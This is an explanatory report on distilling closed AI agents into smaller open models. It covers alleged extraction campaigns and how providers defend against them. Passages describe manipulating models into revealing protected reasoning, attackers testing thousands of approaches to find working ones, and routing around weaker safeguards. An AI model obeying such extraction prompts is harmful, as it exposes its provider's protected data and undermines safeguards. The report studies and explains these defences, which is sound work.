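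### What the teacher's outputs cost

Lù and Reddy kept 16,353 responses, which averaged 1,920 characters each, or about 31.4 million characters in total. At four characters per token, a common rule of thumb, that is 7.8 million tokens. Google's *Start building with Gemini 3* gives the launch price of Gemini 3 Pro as $12 per million output tokens, so the text that the student learned to imitate cost about $94.

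The full cost was higher than this estimate, which leaves out hidden thinking, charged by Google at the same rate as visible output, and input, charged at $2 per million tokens. An agent sends a whole page at every step, so if a page averages 10,000 tokens, the input for the kept steps alone adds about $327. The estimate also excludes the 1,500 explorations, the writing of the tasks, the judging and the runs that the judge rejected. Training takes 96 to 128 chip-hours, or roughly $290 to $380 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour.

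Even if the missing items made the teacher's bill thirty times as large, it would be under $3,000. The main stage of training a leading model costs vastly more, but the comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because Lù and Reddy paid only to improve Qwen3.5-9B, which Alibaba had already paid to train. Before it was trained on any of Gemini's output, the student could read, write code and complete almost a third of the WebArena tasks.

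### When the student leaves the teacher's path

A student that imitates successful runs is trained only on the situations that a competent agent gets into, so its own mistakes put it in situations that its training data doesn't cover. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) gives an example with GPT-4.1 as teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student. On a search task, the teacher made steady progress, while the student kept trying slightly different versions of a query that didn't work.

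This hurts most on long tasks. A student that chooses well 95% of the time at each step and can't recover from a bad choice will finish about 70% of seven-step tasks and 8% of fifty-step tasks. Real agents recover from some errors, so these figures are too low, but the same effect may explain why a student might do well on short tasks and still fail on WorkArena++.

The classic remedy, from 2011, is to let the student act and then have the teacher supply the actions the student should have taken in the situations it reached. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, adapted this to closed teachers. Their student was the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, and their teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They first trained the student on the teacher's successful runs in the usual way, then ran it on the training tasks and kept the failed runs. GPT-5.5 read each failed run,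 found the earliest step that led to the failure, and rewrote the student's reasoning and action from that step onwards.

In one run, the student was working through a shopping list. After buying a bottle of juice, it clicked on a search box to look for the next item. GPT-5.5 replaced the click with a return to the shop's main page.

Ishmam and Marino found that the student model assigned far lower probability to the reasoning in GPT-5.5's corrections than to its own writing, while the corrected actions were much closer to what it would have produced itself. Because the loss is largest on unlikely tokens, ordinary training mostly taught the student to copy GPT-5.5's phrasing, and the actions that fixed the failures made up only a few per cent of the loss. So they showed GPT-5.5 samples of the student's writing and asked for corrections in that style. They also gave more weight to sentences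 that made the right action more likely, and added a penalty to keep the student's reasoning close to how it wrote before training.

On TimeWarp, a test with websites in the styles of different periods, the student succeeded at 1.0% of tasks before training. It reached 9.7% after learning to imitate only the teacher's actions, and 29.8% after learning to imitate the teacher's reasoning as well. With the rewritten failures, it reached 41.1%, compared with 33.0% when the corrections were in GPT-5.5's own style. GPT-5.5 scored 70.9%.

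Some of the student's largest improvements were in checking its work and getting out of loops, which plain imitation had failed to teach. However, on a second benchmark that uses live websites, no method got the student above 8%, and most of the gains came on the easy tasks, which take fewer steps.

### The teacher as grader

A teacher can also train a student by scoring the student's own attempts, without writing anything for it to copy. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which training makes a model's high-scoring attempts more likely.

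Suppose a student tries the Lyon expense form four times and the teacher gives the attempts 2, 4, 4 and 10 out of 10. The average is 5. One common method trains the student using each score's difference from the average, here −3, −1, −1 and +5. It raises the probability of the tokens the student wrote in the last attempt and lowers the probability of those in the others. Then the student tries again, and the teacher scores the new attempts. Lù and Reddy's judge does simpler scoring. It scores the teacher's runs once and only decides which to keep.

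Because the student practises in situations it reaches itself, it avoids the main weakness of imitation. It also keeps its own style. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version of on-policy distillation for closed teachers. The teacher and the student each write several answers to a prompt, and the feedback on the student's answers is based on the teacher's. *SODA* describes an alternative in which another model learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and the student trains to raise its own score. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning, among other things.

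Scores carry much less information than demonstrations. A run of thirty steps may produce a single score, and the student has to work out by trial which steps led to it. If every attempt fails, all the scores are the same and the student learns nothing, a real risk for a model that starts with a 1% success rate. Ishmam and Marino tried reinforcement learning with task success as the only score. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen reached 30.4%, hardly better than with imitation. A small model from Google's Gemma series reached 20.7%, well below the 29.4% it got from imitation. A teacher that grades each step or gives partial credit would provide more to learn from, but it would have to read every attempt, and reinforcement learning uses a great many. Developers therefore often begin with imitation, so that the student succeeds some of the time, and add scores later.

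### Distillation in two stages

Every method described so far sends requests to the closed model for each student. A developer can reduce the number of requests by first training a large open-weight model on the closed model's outputs, then using that model to teach small ones.

The best-known case of the second stage is DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and of six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion. It made the smaller models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, and used no reinforcement learning on them. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then solved 47.0% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The same Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's outputs solved 72.6%. The six smaller models learned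 written reasoning but were not trained to use tools. Whether R1's own development drew on a closed model is disputed.

Later work has applied the second stage to agents. Kang and colleagues used an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters as the teacher. *AgentTune* uses a trained 9-billion-parameter agent to teach students with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the larger student can run entirely on a company's own machines.

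With an open teacher, developers can also use the classic distillation loss, which trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, because anyone who runs the model can read them. Ishmam and Marino point out that methods using these probabilities need a teacher and a student with the same vocabulary. Models from one family often share one. *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) uses the open-weight Qwen3-32B to teach students in situations that the students have reached themselves. With a closed teacher, this kind of training can use only the teacher's text.

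The drawback is that an open model is a weaker teacher than the closed model it replaces. When Ishmam and Marino replaced GPT-5.5 with Qwen-3.8 27B as the editor of failed runs, the student's score fell from 41.1% to 26.9%. A large open model can't pass on to any of its students what it failed to learn in the first stage.

Only the first stage leaves a record with the closed model's provider. The developer can run the second on rented or private hardware, as often as they like and for any number of students. A developer can also skip the first stage by using published trajectories. Lù and Reddy announced that they would release all of theirs, which would let someone train a student on Gemini 3 Pro's work without opening an account with Google.

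## How outputs are collected from closed models and how providers try to prevent it

Lù and Reddy plan to publish their trajectories, which is one of several open ways for a closed model's outputs to reach other developers. The companies accused of unauthorised distillation in 2026 allegedly sought much the same kind of text, but they had no agreement with the model's owner and are said to have used fake or stolen accounts.

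### Permitted uses and published data

Distillation is easiest for a developer using its own model, because the developer can save reasoning that customers never see, read the model's output probabilities, and make as many requests as its chips can handle.

A closed model's contract terms determine whether customers may train other models on its outputs. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reports that OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic restricts the training of competing systems without its permission. Earlier versions of OpenAI's business terms made an exception for models that only sort or classify data, provided the customer didn't sell them. A shop that trains a program to sort its own email is unlikely to breach such terms,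 while a company that trains a general-purpose agent for sale probably does. University projects are harder to judge because it isn't obvious when a research model competes with a commercial one.

Developers can usually avoid bans on distillation by using an open-weight model as the teacher. DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows distillation, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under a standard open-source licence that doesn't forbid it.

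Published datasets are harder for a provider to control, since a contract generally binds only the customer who agreed to it. Someone who downloads that customer's saved outputs may not have agreed to any contract. The Reuters investigation describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Developers can train on such a dataset repeatedly without querying OpenAI's models again. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appealed to teams short of computing power because they could reuse the output of one expensive query.

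Breaking a provider's terms isn't automatically theft. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that calling every such breach theft would stretch the word without limit. It also argues that trade-secret claims over distillation are very unlikely to succeed under current US law. It considers false identities and other ways around access limits more serious, since they could support a civil or criminal claim. Most of the 2026 allegations involve both a breach of terms and evasion of access limits.

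### Anthropic's allegations

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (each a request to the model and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it wrote to two US senators that Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to collect Claude's responses, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September it published new counts and said it had stopped campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February.

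| Company | Period, where given (2026) | Exchanges counted by Anthropic | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | | over 150,000 | February |
| Moonshot | | over 3.4 million | February |
| MiniMax | | over 13 million | February |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | June |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | September |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | September |
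| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | September |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | September |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | September |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap, so they can't be added. None of the figures is a count of training examples, because a single agent run of seven steps adds seven to the total. Anthropic also writes that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and that Alibaba used Claude partly to build its own training systems. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes it harder to tell which company sent which requests.

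The companies mainly sought the skills that agents need. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's requests in the first set of cases focused on reasoning, tool use, coding and computer use, and MiniMax's on coding and tool coordination. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

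Lù and Reddy had to invent 250 fictional people to get a varied set of tasks. A company with its own customers can use their tasks instead. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently passed requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar with selected users of coding agents. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but later replayed their sessions through Claude. If these accounts are right, these companies sent the work of people who had chosen a Chinese model to an American company without their knowledge. In one case this exposed live passwords for a Russian government database.

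Anthropic says it is highly confident about who ran the campaigns. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers through request metadata, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with MiniMax's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. These methods are reasonable, but outsiders have only Anthropic's description of the evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject and has long argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Fortune (2026) reported the February accusations alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models.

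The accused companies have publicly answered few of these accusations. DeepSeek denied an older accusation that it had trained R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, the company said its base model had learned from ordinary web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Alibaba didn't respond to Reuters' questions in November. Two people familiar with how Chinese developers work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in the developers' progress, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

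### Other accounts of the campaigns

Google's threat intelligence group reported in February 2026 that somebody had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it write out its reasoning. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign that began in the first week of July. The operators wanted the protected reasoning of OpenAI's models, the record a model keeps while it works through a task. OpenAI says they manipulated the model into revealing this reasoning, and did not break its encryption or get into a database or anyone's stored conversations. OpenAI attributed part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that it offered no hard evidence for this.

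The US government had made the broadest accusation three weeks earlier, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI dated 8 September 2026. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. Anthropic's list includes all of these companies except StepFun. The advisory omits Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic named that month.

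Some of the advisory's details are puzzling. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before GPT-5 came out in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek updated during 2025, but Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the stated period. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, though anyone can download its weights and its licence permits distillation.

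The agencies also claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable generally available model when it launched in June, so if the claim is true, a new model's skills had started to spread within months. But Anthropic says that the vast majority of the relayed Moonshot requests in its ten-day example went to Opus, an older and weaker series. The two accounts may describe different traffic.

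Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents published by Chinese institutions, and concluded in November that distillation from American models had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Alibaba's researchers, for instance, described in April 2025 using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for small Qwen models. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, had GPT-4o write plans for teams of agents working on programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work. An earlier Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found Chinese military researchers training models on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic.

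This is the strongest public evidence that the practice is common, because the developers described it themselves. It is weaker evidence about the large campaigns, since a paper that reports 5,000 saved answers doesn't show that its authors' institution also ran thousands of fake accounts.

### Proxy resellers

A company that can't open an account with Anthropic or OpenAI can buy access from someone who has one. Proxy resellers, often called transfer stations in China, hold large numbers of accounts and send their customers' requests through them. Some of the accounts were opened with false identities or stolen payment cards, and others belong to real businesses whose API keys the reseller has obtained. The requests appear to the provider to come from a customer in a permitted country, and the reseller passes the answers back to its own customers.

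Output collection survives account bans because it doesn't depend on any single account. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. According to the US agencies, the accused companies also spread their requests over cloud platforms and services that combine many providers' models, and switch automatically when one route is blocked.

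Every prompt and reply passes through the reseller's machines, so resellers can also save the exchanges and sell them as training data, often without telling the users. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such transcripts, and that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax, which led Anthropic to conclude that MiniMax set it up to collect exchanges.

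A developer who buys saved transcripts never sends a request to the closed model. The provider sees many programmers doing real work through a suspicious intermediary, and their requests don't look like distillation because the programmers didn't write them for that purpose.

### Checking accounts and traffic

Providers' first defence is to make accounts harder to get and keep. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most. By September its systems could require proof of identity when an account showed signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and the company banned accounts whose holders didn't provide it. The US agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more usage than their price would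 suggest.

These checks hinder a large campaign more than a small one. Going by the June figures, Alibaba's accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each. Lù and Reddy's student model was trained on 16,353 responses. If exploration, failed runs and judging brought the total to 60,000 requests, that would take about 50 accounts at Alibaba's rate, or one ordinary account with a program sending requests heavily. Someone who wants to copy one skill into a small agent may therefore not need a fake identity.

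The second defence is to recognise distillation in the traffic. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling the model to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are a sign that somebody is building a training set. The company has classifiers to detect these patterns, and separate ones to detect attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning.

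Anthropic puts the classifiers' false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). That is low for a chat, but it matters more for an agent, which may send dozens of requests to finish one task. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and the errors were random, an agent that makes 50 requests per task would be wrongly blocked at least once in nearly 5% of its tasks (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). In practice, the errors probably concentrate on a few developers whose work resembles distillation, such as those who ask for detailed reasoning thousands of times to test a product. Some of them also pay for wrongly blocked requests, because since 24 September Anthropic has again charged for certain requests that it blocks before Claude answers, in categories where it measures false positives below 0.1%.

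Closing accounts one at a time gives the operator time to replace them, so providers try to find the whole group first. In the first set of cases, DeepSeek's accounts could be identified by their identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic now tries to attribute a reseller's accounts to a particular organisation before it acts. It has shut down tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to an automatically generated summary in DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026).

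Bans on this scale must slow data collection, but operators easily find new accounts. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Pressure at one company can also send distillers to another. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable 5 but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. By its account, Zhipu then switched to another American company's best model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers, because its employees judged the safeguards on those two models to be weaker. To deal with this, Anthropic and the US agencies both recommend that companies share warning signs with each other.

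### Hiding the reasoning

A provider has to give customers a model's answers and, if the model is an agent, its actions, but it doesn't have to show the reasoning behind them. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and a summary is less useful for training another model than the full text.

The teacher's reasoning matters a good deal for small web agents, which did much worse in both Lù and Reddy's and Ishmam and Marino's tests when they learned from its actions alone. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) is partly about how much that reasoning helps students in cybersecurity. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes the company's experiment. OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security work, some with the teacher's exact reasoning and some with high-level summaries, and then gave them a little reinforcement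 learning. The students trained on the exact reasoning did better.

In long agent sessions, a model works better if it can see its earlier reasoning, but the customer's program usually stores the conversation and sends it back with each request. Providers that hide the reasoning from customers therefore return it in a form that only their servers can read. Distillers then try to get the model to reveal it in a later request.

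Providers have begun to limit where the protected reasoning works. Anthropic restricts its transfer between models, conversations and accounts. With Fable 5.1 it introduced "preserved thinking", which stops API accounts opened since 31 August from changing the instructions, tools or messages that came before a piece of reasoning. OpenAI drops the reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. It also scans what the model sends to its tools for leaked reasoning.

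These protections also cause problems for honest developers. Some agent programs shorten or rewrite old messages when a session grows long, and Anthropic acknowledges that some customers had to update their software. O'Shei, who builds such systems, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and can't read them. He adds that the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, so hiding it lets a bad run continue for longer before anyone notices. This complicates oversight, because the person responsible for the agent can't read the full reasoning, although the provider still can.

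### How well the new defences work

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates from early evidence that distillers now extract 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before.

Radar Digital stresses that the estimate is Anthropic's own. It covers only extraction that Anthropic can detect or infer. The company admits that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the full set of defences, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last.

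A 99% cut can still leave many examples. If all 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba had yielded usable reasoning, one per cent of them would be 1.5 million, about 90 times as many examples as Lù and Reddy used. The real number is certainly smaller, because many of those exchanges served other purposes. Such a cut is probably a serious obstacle for a company that wants to match Claude in every area, but it may only delay someone who needs a few thousand good runs on one kind of task.

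OpenAI instead measured how often attacks by its own testers succeeded. Attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the DoNews summary, the success rate for extracting reasoning about the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9% in tests with six attacking models.

An average like this can make the defence look stronger than it is, because attackers drop the methods that fail. One of the companies in Anthropic's September cases first ran a trial of more than 12,000 requests, each with a different approach. Nearly all of them failed, and the company then built a larger campaign on the few that had worked. To stop such an attacker, the provider needs to find and block the rare successful methods quickly, and the average is a poor measure of how quickly it can do that.

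Attackers may not need the exact reasoning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) report in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that information easily available from current APIs can improve a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden text. In OpenAI's experiment, however, students did worse with summaries, even after light reinforcement learning. Both results could be right if the outcome depends on how much later training the students receive.

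### Outputs that teach less

A provider could also leave the text visible but change it so that a student model learns little from it. The US agencies recommend a version of this, advising companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. They warn that the accused firms already check for such changes by testing the quality of the outputs they collect.

In 2025, Savani, Kolter and colleagues proposed a systematic method called antidistillation sampling. The teacher model often has several acceptable choices for the next token, and the method makes it more likely to pick those that would most harm a student model trained on them.

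To find those, the provider needs a stand-in for the unknown student, usually a small open model. Let S(v) be the probability that the stand-in gives to token v. Training on v moves the stand-in's weights in the direction that raises ln S(v). The provider wants to know whether that movement also makes the stand-in worse at, say, mathematics, but testing every possible token separately would take far too long.

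There is a shortcut. For small changes to the weights, the effect of training on v on the mathematics error is proportional to the effect that a step towards more error has on ln S(v). (Both equal the product of the same two gradients, and the order doesn't matter.) So the provider makes one copy of the stand-in, moves its weights a small distance ε in the direction that makes its mathematics worse, and compares the two versions:

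harm(v) ≈ [ln S′(v) − ln S(v)] / ε

Here S′ is the damaged copy. If it likes a token better than the undamaged version does, then learning that token tends to make a student worse. The provider makes the damaged copy once, in advance, and runs both versions alongside the teacher. The teacher then draws each token with a weight of

T(v) × exp[λ × harm(v)]

where T(v) is its ordinary probability and λ sets how strong the effect should be.

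The web agent gives "click" a probability of 0.7, "scroll" 0.2 and "search" 0.1. If λ × harm is −0.5 for "click", because a student would benefit from learning it, +0.5 for "scroll" and 0 for "search", then after rescaling the probabilities to add up to one, the agent clicks about 50% of the time, scrolls 39% and searches 12%. If clicking was the right action, the harm to the agent's performance outweighs the protection against copying. The method does less harm in a long piece of reasoning, where the teacher can vary its wording without changing the result. Savani and colleagues tested it on mathematics problems and found that, for the same loss in the teacher's accuracy, students learned much less than they did when the teacher wrote more randomly.

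Agents seem a difficult case for this method because their actions are short and the page or program that receives them tolerates little error. The provider could apply the method only to accounts it suspects, as the agencies advise. But an honest customer suspected by mistake would then get worse work with no error message, whereas a developer whose request is blocked at least knows that something is wrong.

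Javaheri and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about how such defences are tested. Researchers usually test them right after distillation, but real developers go on to train the student with reinforcement learning, and some defences that look effective before this training fail after it. If imitation only has to make the student succeed some of the time, a defence has to keep it below that level, which is much harder than lowering its score. Javaheri and colleagues think defences that work on whole batches of outputs could be more effective.

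### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark doesn't stop a student from learning, but it may allow the provider to prove afterwards where the student learned. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each position, one "green" and one "red", and the division depends on the preceding words. The model gives green tokens a slight preference. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count. If a text has N tokens and G of them are green, the usual test statistic is

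z = (G − N/2) / (√N / 2)

which stays near zero for ordinary text. A text of 1,000 tokens with 560 green ones gives z = 3.8, which happens by chance about once in 14,000 texts.

A student trained on watermarked text picks up some of the bias toward green tokens. The bias may be tiny, but a tester can make up for that with a longer sample. If the student chooses green tokens 51% of the time, 62,500 tokens are enough to reach z = 5. An unbiased student would score that high about once in 3.5 million tests. Sander and colleagues named this effect "radioactivity" in a 2024 paper. With access to the student's weights, they could detect it with high confidence when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Publishing a student's weights therefore makes it easier to test.

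Fingerprints work in a similar way with rarer signals. A provider might have its model give a peculiar answer to an unusual question and later check whether a suspected student model repeats it. Fingerprints can also be accidental. Some open-weight models have identified as ChatGPT or Claude when asked who made them, but this is poor evidence of distillation because the web is full of conversations with both, where a model could have picked up the answer.

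Even a strong statistical match can show only that a model learned from Claude's text, not how its developer got the text. The developer may have run thousands of fake accounts, bought transcripts from a reseller, or downloaded a public dataset in good faith. A developer can also weaken the match by having another model rewrite the text before training. Watermarks, which show that the text reached the student model, would help most in combination with account records that show who collected it.

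### Copies already made

All these defences give providers more time to monitor agents. While the newest skills are available only through an API, anyone who wants to use them has to send requests that the provider can log and refuse. If unauthorised distillation becomes slower or more expensive, that period lasts longer, and the next open-weight agent may be somewhat weaker when it appears.

These defenses do nothing about models that people have already downloaded. A provider that closes a fraudulent account can't take back the transcripts saved from it, and a watermark that proves where a student came from doesn't let the provider see what the student is doing. People can also build further models from the downloaded copies. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen3.5 and its successors. Lù and Reddy downloaded Qwen3.5 to build their web agent, so if Anthropic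 is right, the agent learned indirectly from Claude as well as from Gemini.

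## How close local agents come to the best closed models

A downloaded agent can move work beyond a provider's monitoring only if it can do the work and its user has a machine that can run it. The most capable open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. Comparisons between the best open and the best closed models therefore overstate the abilities of agents that people run entirely on their own hardware.

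### How much memory a model needs

A model's weights take up

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, and users compress them to 4 bits, which somewhat reduces quality. The 9 billion parameters of Lù and Reddy's web agent take 18 gigabytes at 16 bits and 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

The chip's memory has to hold more than the model's weights. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, calculated how large a model fits on a single gaming card. It allowed about 2 gigabytes for software and about 7 for the "KV cache", which stores intermediate results for text the model has already read so that the chip doesn't recompute them for every new token. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes and cost under $2,500 at the time, had room left for a 4-bit model with about 40 billion parameters.

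The 7 gigabytes cover only 8,000 tokens of text, and an agent may read more than that on one web page. By Epoch's figures, the cache grows to about 16 gigabytes at 20,000 tokens. The same card would then fit a model of only about 25 billion parameters, although programmers can shrink the cache.

Amazon Ergo, an open-weight model from December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for any one token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters. At 4 bits, its weights take up 550 gigabytes, more than seventeen RTX 5090s can hold. In practice, the largest open models run on servers. A user can keep part of such a model in the computer's ordinary memory or compress it further, but Epoch notes that doing so greatly reduces speed or quality.

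### Small agents against GPT-5

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested what smaller models can do with tools. It compared 16 open-weight models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, to OpenAI's GPT-5 across 16,542 scored runs. The models worked in a small invented database with eight tools, which let them do things such as look up a record, check a constraint or submit a decision. The 30 tasks were split into six levels of difficulty. The hardest level required a plan of around ten tool calls that kept to a set of constraints throughout.

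The best open model overall was the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, which ran on a Mac.

| Level | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 100% | 80.0% |
| One tool call | 100% | 97.8% |
| Two calls, the second using the first's result | 73.3% | 82.2% |
| Choosing the next step from a result | 53.3% | 51.1% |
| Combining several sources that conflict | 40.0% | 42.2% |
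| Long planning under constraints | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| All tasks | 60.0% | 59.6% |

The overall difference between Gemma and GPT-5 is 0.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.1 to +5.8. Karmakar and Chatterjee had decided in advance to treat models within ten points of each other as equivalent, so this counts as a tie. Gemma cost about 0.2 cents per completed task, compared with 3.3 cents for GPT-5, and took less than half the time.

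The tie depends heavily on the easiest level. All nine of GPT-5's failures there came from one task, summarising an incident, where it used technical words that the automatic checker didn't recognise. Karmakar and Chatterjee count these as real failures, since smaller models passed the same task. If GPT-5 had passed those nine runs, its total would have been 63%, still close to Gemma's, but Gemma would no longer have a lead on the easiest level to make up for its losses on harder levels.

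On the long-planning tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 5 of 49 runs and Gemma in none. Ministral 3, an open model with just 8 billion parameters, had the highest score at this level, 16%. Gemma ran out of steps in 41% of its attempts and called tools that didn't exist in 36%. GPT-5 never called a nonexistent tool, but it often gave up partway. Each level had only five tasks, so these figures are weak evidence about planning in general.

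On one planning task, Ministral did the work correctly but failed to submit the result. When Karmakar and Chatterjee added a line saying that it must submit, it went from 0 successes in 5 runs to 5 in 5. The same line had no effect on four other models. A benchmark that gives every model the same instructions can therefore underrate a local agent, whose user can keep adjusting the instructions until it works.

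GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was also eight months older than Gemma 4. On an index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-5 scores 150, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores 158 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 163. AgentFloor is evidence that a model on a good home computer could match an eight-month-old closed model at short, structured work.

### How far behind the best open models are

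Several groups have measured how many months open-weight models trail closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on its index and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. That date was, on average, four months earlier. This is a lenient test, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of random resamplings of the data. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag was six months.

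*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer estimate, based on scores on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures are differences between dates and don't account for error in the scores.

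Both estimates may be too short. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, probably because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. Closed labs also hold back some of their strongest models, so the frontier is further ahead than public scores show.

For agents, task length matters as much as the score. METR, an evaluation group, measures the task length, in hours of a skilled person's time, at which a model fails half the time. Mozilla fitted METR's data and found that open models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the best closed model manages 12-hour tasks, the best open one manages tasks of about 7 hours. By the same fit, the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models,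 so they have been catching up.

The gap also varies by skill. Mozilla lists Kimi K3, the July 2026 predecessor of K3.1 Pro, at 88.3 on a test of command-line work, half a point below GPT-5.6 Sol. On professional knowledge work graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, so graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. Most of these results come from the companies that sell the models.

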